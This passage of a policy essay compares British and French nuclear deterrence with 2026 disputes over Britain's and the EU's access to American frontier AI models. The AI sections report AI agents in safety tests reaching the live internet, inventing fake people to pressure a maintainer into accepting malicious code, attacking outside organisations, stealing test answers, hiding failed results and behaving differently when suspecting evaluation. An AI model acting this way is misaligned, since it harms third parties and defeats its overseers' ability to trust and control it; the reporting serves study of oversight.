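In June 1962, at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara publicly repeated the criticism of small national nuclear forces that he had first made privately in Athens. He called them "expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He also thought they were dangerous because they could ruin his plans for controlling a nuclear war. He wanted the alliance to attack military targets first and hold back from cities, so that the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare Western cities too. An ally that fired a few missiles at Moscow on its own could remove that reason.

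A week after the Ann Arbor speech, McNamara said he had not meant Britain, whose bombers operated under joint plans with the Americans. The clarification spared Macmillan some embarrassment, but did so by denying that the British force was independent in the sense that mattered to British politicians.

Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, defended the European forces in his March 1963 article *NATO's Nuclear Dilemma*. Hoell lists it among the works arguing that some spread of nuclear weapons could increase stability. Kissinger thought a country fighting for its survival could make a more believable threat than an ally across an ocean, and that separate forces would complicate an attacker's calculations.

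McNamara was largely right that small independent nuclear forces were expensive and prone to obsolescence, as Britain found with Blue Streak and Chevaline. His claim that they lacked credibility is more open to dispute, because if the chance that Britain would fire alone was high enough to alarm Washington, it was probably high enough to make Moscow somewhat more cautious too.

Kissinger's reply is much weaker when the country attacked is another ally than when it is Britain or France itself. A French president asked to risk Paris to defend Hamburg, or today Tallinn, faces the same dilemma as an American president, but has fewer weapons and a much smaller country.

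### What Moscow believed

The second-centre argument is about what an adversary thinks, and there is little direct evidence of this. Soviet negotiators repeatedly demanded compensation for British and French missiles, so they evidently thought the missiles worth counting. But they would have had reason to demand this even if they thought London and Paris would always follow Washington, because compensation could have meant a larger Soviet arsenal or a smaller American one.

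Warsaw Pact military plans are more revealing, but the evidence is mixed. In 2005 the Polish government released a map from the 1979 exercise Seven Days to the River Rhine. It shows nuclear strikes on West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark, but none on Britain or France. Some commentators concluded that the two countries' own nuclear weapons had protected them. However, the planned advance stopped at the Rhine, so the planners may have had less reason to strike further west.

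A Czechoslovak war plan of October 1964 called for troops to advance through southern Germany into France and reach the Lyon area by the ninth day. France's first nuclear bombers went on alert that year. The planners may not have taken account of such a new and small force, but they clearly did not regard French territory as off limits.

Neither plan records what the political leadership in Moscow thought. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, and nobody can separate the effect of a few hundred British and French warheads from the effect of thousands of American ones. The case for second centres therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how a cautious leader ought to behave. That is a respectable basis for policy, but it does not show that British or French forces ever changed a Soviet decision.

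### Doubts about American protection

The argument matters more if the chance that the United States would retaliate, *a* in the formula, is falling. A British government with an independent 30 per cent chance of retaliating adds only 3 percentage points to the combined chance when *a* is 90 per cent, but 27 points when *a* is 10 per cent.

European governments have had several reasons to lower their estimate of how likely a US president would be to use nuclear weapons to defend them. Flatoff (2026), in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, lists President Trump's threats to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and his remark in January 2026 that he was not sure NATO would come to America's aid. In its National Defense Strategy that month, the US government called Russia a "manageable threat to NATO's eastern members" and told Europe to take primary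 responsibility for its own defence. The United States has not withdrawn its protection, however, and still keeps about a hundred nuclear bombs at bases in five NATO countries.

In a speech on 29 January, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany was discussing a joint nuclear umbrella with its European allies, but insisted that it would not have nuclear weapons itself. The French specialist Bruno Tertrais said that such talk from Germany would have been unimaginable five years earlier. Marko Mihkelson, chairman of the Estonian parliament's foreign affairs committee, suggested building an independent European deterrent on the French force because this would be the quickest and cheapest way to get one.

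### Britain's nuclear-capable aircraft

Britain's first response was to move closer to the American arrangements. At the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, Keir Starmer's government announced that it would buy F-35A fighters for the alliance's nuclear air mission. These can carry American B61 bombs, unlike the version of the F-35 that the Royal Air Force already flies. The RAF plans to base the new aircraft at Marham in Norfolk and normally use them to train pilots.

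The purchase had yet to happen as of October 2026, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). The ministry presents it as part of "a more European NATO", alongside £63 billion of spending over four years on nuclear submarines, a new warhead and related work.

The aircraft do not add a separate nuclear decision-maker, because a British crew could drop an American bomb only if the American president and the British prime minister both agreed, after NATO's Nuclear Planning Group had given political approval. In the invented example, where each government has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing and decides independently, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both agree. With Trident, either government can act alone, so there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one does.

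The better argument for the aircraft is political. Allies can see them move in a crisis, whereas submarines have to stay hidden. Taking part also spreads the work and risk of the American mission, which may encourage Washington to maintain it. But the weapons cannot be used without American permission, so they do little to address the worry that the Americans will not act.

### The Northwood Declaration

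In July 2025, at Northwood, the British military headquarters outside London, Starmer and President Macron declared that British and French nuclear forces "are independent, but can be coordinated". They also agreed that there was "no extreme threat to Europe that would not prompt a response" by both countries, a sentence that CSIS treats as the model for France's later offer to other allies.

Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 1995, when John Major and Jacques Chirac said they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one country that did not also threaten the other's. The Northwood wording goes further because it covers Europe as a whole, but it does not specify the response, so either government could meet the commitment with conventional forces or sanctions. It also does not define an extreme threat, so each country can decide that a particular threat does not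 qualify.

The declaration also created a nuclear steering group, co-chaired by France and Britain, which Flatoff reports first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. The two governments announced further progress in November 2026 in a joint statement on the Élysée's website, *Le groupe de pilotage franco-britannique sur le nucléaire fait avancer les travaux* (2026).

Coordination could weaken the case for having separate centres. If London and Paris always decided together, an adversary would in effect face one European decision-maker, and deterring either capital would deter both. But each might be more willing to act without the Americans if it knew it would not be acting alone. In the formula, coordination makes the two choices less independent but could raise *b*, and nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

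### Macron's speech of 2 March 2026

France offered its neighbours a "strategic dialogue" about its deterrent in 2020, but few showed much public interest. Macron presented a more concrete plan, which he called forward deterrence (*dissuasion avancée*), on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the Brittany base for France's missile submarines. European partners could take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily deploy nuclear-capable aircraft on their territory.

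In the same speech, Macron announced France's first increase in warheads since 1992, without giving a figure. The main military reason was that other countries' missile defences had improved, so fewer French warheads would get through. CSIS's analysts think the increase was also meant to reassure allies. Even if 290 warheads might have been enough to deter an attack on France, those allies had grown used to the American approach, in which the number of warheads matters.

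The French president would still decide alone whether to use France's nuclear weapons. Macron ruled out shared planning, joint decisions on nuclear use and any collective definition of France's vital interests. He said those interests had a European dimension, but did not say which attacks on which countries would affect them. Under the American arrangement in NATO, by contrast, allies join in nuclear planning and some provide aircraft to carry American bombs, although the American president also makes the final decision on using them.

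*Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes a French offer of overflights and temporary visits by aircraft of its strategic air forces, without permanent bases for nuclear weapons abroad. French crews would keep control throughout, so France would not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to another state. Sending the aircraft to Poland during a crisis would signal that France regarded the crisis as its own, and withdrawing them would be easier than closing a base.

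In return, France wants partners to contribute to early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, an arrangement French officials call *épaulement*, or shouldering. These forces would help protect French nuclear aircraft on their way to a target and give Europeans more ways to resist a limited attack before any president had to consider using nuclear weapons.

### Partners and exercises in 2026

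France's forward deterrence initiative had ten partners by mid-September. Xinhua's *Finland joins France's nuclear deterrence initiative* (2026) lists them as Germany, Britain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. Britain differs from the others because it has its own nuclear weapons and a separate agreement with France.

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
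| 2 March | France and Germany announce a joint nuclear steering group |
| 14 September | Finland joins, after Norway earlier in the year |
| 14 October | The Franco-Dutch steering group meets for the first time |
| 20–21 October | British fighters join a French nuclear exercise |
| 16–18 November | French strategic aircraft exercise in Sweden |
| 2–3 December | France issues joint statements with the Netherlands and Denmark |

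In the October exercise, called Rummy, French Rafale jets took off from Saint-Dizier in eastern France and simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, with British Typhoons as escorts. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons. British officials had attended similar French exercises, but British aircraft had never taken part. An analyst quoted in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) called it "a revolution" for a French force that had operated entirely on its own since the 1960s.

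The November exercise was the first with Sweden under the new policy. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* describes Rafales and a tanker operating with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden, again without nuclear weapons. The exercise resembled an ordinary one between two air forces, but the visit by French nuclear-capable aircraft was a large political change for Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for two centuries before joining NATO in 2024.

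Partners have also set their own limits. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Joint Statement on Finland’s Participation in French Forward Deterrence* (2026) promises a steering group within months and mentions strategic signalling and managing escalation below the nuclear threshold. But President Alexander Stubb said that Finland would not accept nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime and that each country would choose how to take part, according to Reuters' *Finland joins France’s nuclear deterrent initiative* (2026).

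The Dutch and Danish arrangements have gone a little further. The Élysée's *La France et les Pays-Bas ont tenu leur première réunion* (2026) announced the Dutch group's October meeting in Paris, after which the two governments issued the *Déclaration conjointe sur le renforcement de la coopération franco-néerlandaise* (2026). Denmark accepted Macron's invitation on the day of his speech and had a joint group with France by December, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration conjointe sur le renforcement de la coopération franco-danoise* (2026). Nine months after the speech, France had set up a network of committees and held two publicised exercises with partners' aircraft, but it had not promised any partner that it would use nuclear weapons on its behalf.

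### Are the forces large enough?

Russia has more than eight times as many usable warheads as Britain and France together. The British and French governments argue that a weaker nuclear power can still deter a stronger one. This is a good argument for attacks on Britain or France themselves being deterred, since a single British submarine could destroy many Russian cities.

France's nuclear deterrent is less convincing against a limited attack on an ally. Suppose Russia seized a strip of Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon against anyone who tried to take it back. A French threat to destroy Russian cities would be hard to believe, because Russia could destroy France in return. The United States has a much wider range of nuclear weapons and could answer one small strike with another. Macron has rejected that approach, and French doctrine allows only one nuclear warning shot before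 a full strike.

France wants stronger European conventional forces to make this problem less likely to arise. Those forces could retake the strip of Estonia, or prevent its capture, without a French nuclear threat. This is sensible, but it makes the success of forward deterrence depend heavily on tanks, missiles and air defences that Europeans have yet to buy.

If Washington also stopped supporting Britain's Trident missiles, France could eventually be the only remaining centre of decision in Europe.

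### French politics and friction with NATO

The new policy also depends heavily on Macron, who cannot stand again when France elects a president in the spring of 2027. Marine Le Pen, of the nationalist National Rally, said in 2025 that the French deterrent must remain French and that nobody should share or delegate it. A president who took that view could let the steering groups lapse without breaking a treaty, and partners would have no means of objecting.

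Macron's supporters can reply that he has not shared the decision with anyone, so forward deterrence gives nationalists less to object to than its name suggests. CSIS points out that he also appears to be using committees and regular exercises to make the policy harder to reverse. These may survive a change of president, since ending them would offend ten governments. But the sole control that makes the policy acceptable in France also makes it unreliable for other countries. American protection has the same weakness, as Europeans have been discovering, although American troops and bases in Europe support it.

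Some allies fear that a European alternative will give the United States an excuse to leave. France has tried to prevent this by consulting Washington before the speech and presenting its plan as an addition to NATO's deterrent. *Dissuasion avancée*, a paper from the Egmont Institute in Brussels, endorses that description in its subtitle. Stubb said that Finland had discussed its decision at length with the Americans and NATO. Temporary visits also avoid direct competition with the American bombs in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, three countries that are now also French partners.

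There is still some risk of confusion because France does not belong to the Nuclear Planning Group. In a crisis, NATO could be preparing one nuclear signal while France sent another. Supporters of second centres see some of this uncertainty as useful because an enemy has to prepare for both. But the allies would face the uncertainty too, and McNamara's worry about one ally upsetting another's attempt to control a war still applies.

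A harder problem for Britain and France is that the argument for a second centre also supports many more. In the invented example, if ten governments each had an independent 30 per cent chance of retaliating, the chance that at least one would do so would be 97 per cent. Poland or Germany could use this reasoning to justify a bomb of its own. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), preventing such a spread is one purpose of the French offer. Brad Roberts, who wrote the preface to Hoell's study, accepts that letting one or a few allies acquire weapons could be justified on deterrence grounds, but expects it to severely damage the non-proliferation system. Britain and France need that system to explain why they should be second centres and their neighbours should not, because deterrence alone gives them no special claim.

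## Britain's AI Security Institute and the 2026 dispute over access to American models

Britain has no equivalent of Trident in artificial intelligence. Its strongest asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body that examines the most capable American models, often before their developers release them. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

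### What the institute does and on what terms

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Bloomberg considers it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

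The institute's staff assess what a frontier model can do, how people might misuse it, and whether it follows its instructions when it works on its own. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix problems. The developer can also switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers would get, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would hide.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could change this. The European Commission, by contrast, has had legal powers over such models since August 2026. Before the September dispute became public, Dacombe (2026) called the British arrangement a "system of patronage" in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*. The arrangement depended on the goodwill of American companies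 and, officials suspected, of the American government.

### What Britain gives in return

The institute's independent specialists examine developers' models for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the United States. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

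The institute's best-known finding came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it was giving AI agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed 122 runs. In ten of them an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

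The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, which Anthropic later called "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) lists unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which leaves one such run among the other 79.

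Developers learned something they needed to know about their models from the episode, but it also exposed a weakness in the institute's methods. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it accepted that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

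The institute has also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In 85 per cent of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. It may therefore have behaved better than it would in real work. It also hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. This is discouraging for developers, who hope to use models to supervise other models and might prefer that testers find such failures before customers do.

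### Agreements without a right of access

Britain has tried for years to strengthen its AI relationship with the United States. In June 2023 Sunak and President Biden signed the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership that covered AI among other technologies. According to a 2025 commentary in The Geopolitics, Britain has long hoped to persuade Washington that a formal AI agreement would help the United States stay ahead of China.

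The closest Britain has come is a partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes, signed in April 2024. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing of advanced models, shared research and model access, and staff exchanges. The two governments added a wider Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on that deal calls them "Participants", the usual word in documents that state intentions rather than create obligations.

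The nuclear treaty of 1958, the Mutual Defence Agreement, deals with things the American government owns or controls by law. The AI models belong to private companies, and the American government had no obvious need to be involved when those companies gave British testers access, so the institute could do without a treaty for nearly three years. During 2026 Washington began to take more control over who could use the models, and Britain had no agreement that covered this.

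### How access was lost

The American government first intervened over the summer, when it banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the ban came after the Commerce Department warned that users might get around the model's safeguards. Stan adds that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Access later resumed.

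In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of that story, also reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases by private companies. Both the report and the denial could be true, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order.

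Anthropic launched two models at the start of September. Kelly (2026) reported on the general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 2 September in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic designed the more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and released it only to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

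The *Financial Times* then revealed that the institute was not among those with access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted on 9 September that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic. In the week that Mythos 5.1 came out, the institute had tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself rated "critical" for cyber capability. At that point, therefore, Britain had lost access to one company's most sensitive model, but not to American models in general.

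The dispute widened later in the month. On 22 September President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

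A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and thought it should go first "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links the request to wider worry in Washington about what hackers could do with new models.

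The security argument has some merit, because if a model can find flaws in widely used software, the government that sees it first can repair its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. But the institute was testing the models for much the same purpose, and Britain is an ally with which the United States shares nuclear secrets. The official also said that the American review had been policy for every new frontier model. If so, either American agencies had already finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra when the institute tested it in early September, or Washington did not apply the policy consistently.

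It is also unclear whether the request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the restriction to a White House order. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with that, since it mentions coordination with the government. But *Politico* did not report the request until three weeks after the launch, and nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic might have acted on an earlier request, or out of caution after the summer's export ban.

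The institute could use the three September releases that were open to customers, but it lost time and probably the chance to test them without safeguards. It had no access to Mythos 5.1.

### How it came back

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, says that American developers could again give the British early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing five weeks later, also treat access as restored, but they rely on the *Telegraph* report.

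Their 17-day figure for the interruption is the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* stories. The interruption lasted more than five weeks if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Butcher, summarising the *Telegraph*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. That is plausible, though a British minister would have an interest in people believing it. American policy was shifting anyway. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although the president had repeatedly rejected binding safety rules.

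The reported change allowed the companies to share models but did not require them to. Britain therefore depended on goodwill again, and now knew that it needed the White House's as well as the companies'. The institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, shows that it is testing new American models again, though Faisal does not say whether this work began before the release.

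AI companies, as well as the American government, can limit what outsiders learn. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The exchange appears in the transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Evaluators who depend on a company for future access have a reason to accept such redactions.

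### The directors' letter of 29 November

At the same hearing, Burnham read from a letter he had received the day before from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published in full that afternoon, is about the risk that AI will develop faster than humans can control it.

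The directors first point out that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

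The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that those techniques have "significant limitations". If AI systems take over more of the research, development could accelerate just as people become less able to monitor it. The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain".

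The institute's results support the part of this argument about control. Mythos 5 attacked real people without instructions to do so, and GPT-6.2 Astra hid its failures. The part about speed relies more on what the companies chose to disclose, because the institute tests finished or nearly finished models and does not observe work inside the laboratories.

This suggests that Britain might need more than the access it recovered in October. A model can help design its successor inside the company for months before anyone considers releasing it, so testing shortly before release would come too late to catch a problem at that stage. Burnham seems to agree, since he told the committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks and might be "embedded within the AI labs". Embedding experts would be a much larger favour to Britain than lending it a model for a few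 days or weeks.

Burnham also used the letter to support his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among members of the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises that the institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and offers other countries the institute's expertise. The Budget added £500 million for testing models, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services, on top of an earlier £200 million. None of these measures gives the institute a legal right of access to models.

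### The comparison with 1946–58

British ministers had been through something similar after the Second World War. The McMahon Act of 1946 ended American help with nuclear weapons, and the 1958 agreement restored it.

| | Nuclear help, 1946–58 | Access to models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | Congress, by law | A White House office, by a request to companies |
| Main reason | To protect atomic secrets | To secure American systems first |
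| How long it lasted | Twelve years, with small exceptions | 17 days between press reports, or over five weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1 |
| What Britain did meanwhile | Built atomic and hydrogen bombs | Lobbied Washington |
| What Britain could offer | A complete weapons programme | Skill in testing other people's models |
| How it returned | A change in the law and a treaty | Reported permission to the companies |

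In both cases Britain had relied on informal promises that did not bind the Americans who later made the decisions. Congress had never heard of Roosevelt's note at Hyde Park. The 2024 partnership was with the American AI institute, part of the Commerce Department, while the 2026 request came from a different office under a different president. British officials had no treaty to cite either time, so they could only argue that cooperation was in America's interest.

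They could make that argument because Britain had some expertise to offer. British weapon scientists impressed the Americans in 1958, and in 2026 the institute had just told Anthropic something important about one of Anthropic's models. Expertise made Britain worth helping, but it was not enough by itself. Britain had been a nuclear power for nearly six years before it got American designs, and the institute's reputation was at its height when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

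British scientists learned to make bombs by making them, and the American refusal to help gave them more reason to continue. The institute, by contrast, learns by testing frontier models, almost all of which belong to American companies. The twelve-year nuclear cut-off made Britain better qualified for American help, but even one year without access to the models might make the institute less useful, because its knowledge would be a year behind a fast-moving field.

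Britain would fail an AI equivalent of the "substantial progress" test that Congress set in 1958. It has many good researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind belongs to an American company. When the United States withheld bomb designs, Britain could still develop its own, more slowly and at greater cost, but it had no such alternative when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

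The speed of the reversal is less reassuring than it looks, because an official who can withdraw a request with a telephone call can make it again the same way. The McMahon Act was hard to change, and the British had to wait for Eisenhower, Sputnik and two acts of Congress. But the arrangement Congress then allowed was also hard to undo, and it has lasted for 68 years.

In 2026 Britain could appeal to companies that owned the technology independently of the American government, an advantage Attlee lacked with the atomic bomb in 1946. The companies have their own reasons to want outside testing, including the reputation it brings, and Burnham told Parliament that people in the laboratories were worried about the lack of guardrails. Britain loses this advantage when the companies follow the White House's wishes, as they seem to have done in September.

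*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. That objection applies less to this comparison than to most, because this one concerns how an ally depends on a supplier, not how the two technologies work. Still, two episodes that differ in length, ownership and stakes are not a basis for predicting how the next American administration will behave.

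### What Britain could do about it

Britain could give the institute a legal right to test, for example by making testing a condition of selling a frontier model in the country. This would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Companies could also respond by launching later in Britain. If the American government forbade early sharing while Britain required it, a developer would have to go against one of them, probably Britain, because it is the smaller market.

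A legal right of access would still be useful in ordinary times. The institute could insist on enough time and a version of each model without safeguards, and it would have less need to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. The drawback is that developers now volunteer information that no statute could easily describe, and companies under legal compulsion tend to hand over only what the law requires.

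Some MPs want to go much further. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to introduce a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. Dacombe thinks fears about AI are leading Britain towards policies that would make it more vulnerable, and would prefer Britain to rely on soft power. A British ban would do little to stop other countries from developing the technology unless it helped persuade them to ban it too.

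A formal agreement with Washington would address the problem of September more directly, since the White House intervened. It could give the institute access at the same time as American agencies, or within a fixed number of days. The nuclear precedent is a reason for low expectations, since even the 1958 treaty lets the supplier decide what weapon information to share.

If an AI agreement copied the nuclear treaty's limits on sharing with third countries, Burnham would find it harder to offer the institute's help to the rest of the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the institute as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Other governments might doubt this if Britain got its access through a bilateral treaty with one of those superpowers. Butcher expects the British and American governments to clash over regulation because Trump prefers to let developers police themselves,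 so the US may not offer a treaty.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could develop Inspect into the standard tool for these checks and help set requirements for testing AI in power stations, hospitals and other critical services. The national accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements. The institute could also lead research on verifying what AI developers are doing and on tracing the actions of AI agents.

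Most of this work could continue if Washington cut off access again. In that respect it resembles Britain's research with Norway on verifying disarmament. But without early access to frontier models, a country may set standards that are already out of date. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff and accept that a wider role would need a political decision to change its remit.

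Building British models would be the most expensive option. John Bates, a software executive and former Cambridge computer scientist, told IT Pro that the 2025 technology deal could leave Britain as an outsourcing hub for American companies rather than "a genuine AI power in its own right". Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* puts the American investment promised under that deal at $200 billion. The British government has set aside far less, £700 million, for testing, cyber defence and related work, and none of it is for building a frontier model.

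A British model would probably also run on American chips, perhaps in American-owned data centres. If the United States stopped cooperating, Britain could keep using a model it already had, much as a submarine on patrol could still fire its missiles, but it might struggle to train the next one. Britain would then have what the nuclear debate calls operational independence, but not procurement independence.

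Britain might not need to match the leaders to benefit from its own AI programme. Its nuclear weapons were still well behind America's when it qualified for American help in 1958. A respectable British model would give the institute something to practise on during a cut-off and might make its scientists more interesting to their American counterparts. However, no American law promises anything in return, so Britain would be spending the money in the hope that a future president would view its AI work as favourably as Eisenhower viewed its nuclear work.

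## The European Union's regulation of frontier AI and its dependence on foreign models

Companies in the European Union make few frontier AI models, but the Union claims the right to regulate every model sold to its 450 million people, wherever it was built. The main rules are in the AI Act, passed in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce them against the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

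Britain's AI Security Institute needs permission to test American models, and it lost some of its access for several weeks in September 2026. The European Commission can demand access and penalize companies that refuse, but only for models they offer in Europe. In 2026 the Union struggled to get access to one of the most capable models.

### What the Commission can do

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties came into force a year before the penalties for breaching them. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused.

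The European Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission may request, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the machines that run it. Testers can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also have the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers did.

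Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores any of these requests. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

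Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

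The Commission's AI Office has a small staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain estimated that supervising general-purpose models would need at least 160 people by 2030.

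### The first cases

In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

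The Commission took no public action at first. An association of small technology firms complained to Soares that Europe had said nothing about the first incident. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

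On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its panel of 60 scientific advisers to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told them that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did on 14 October.

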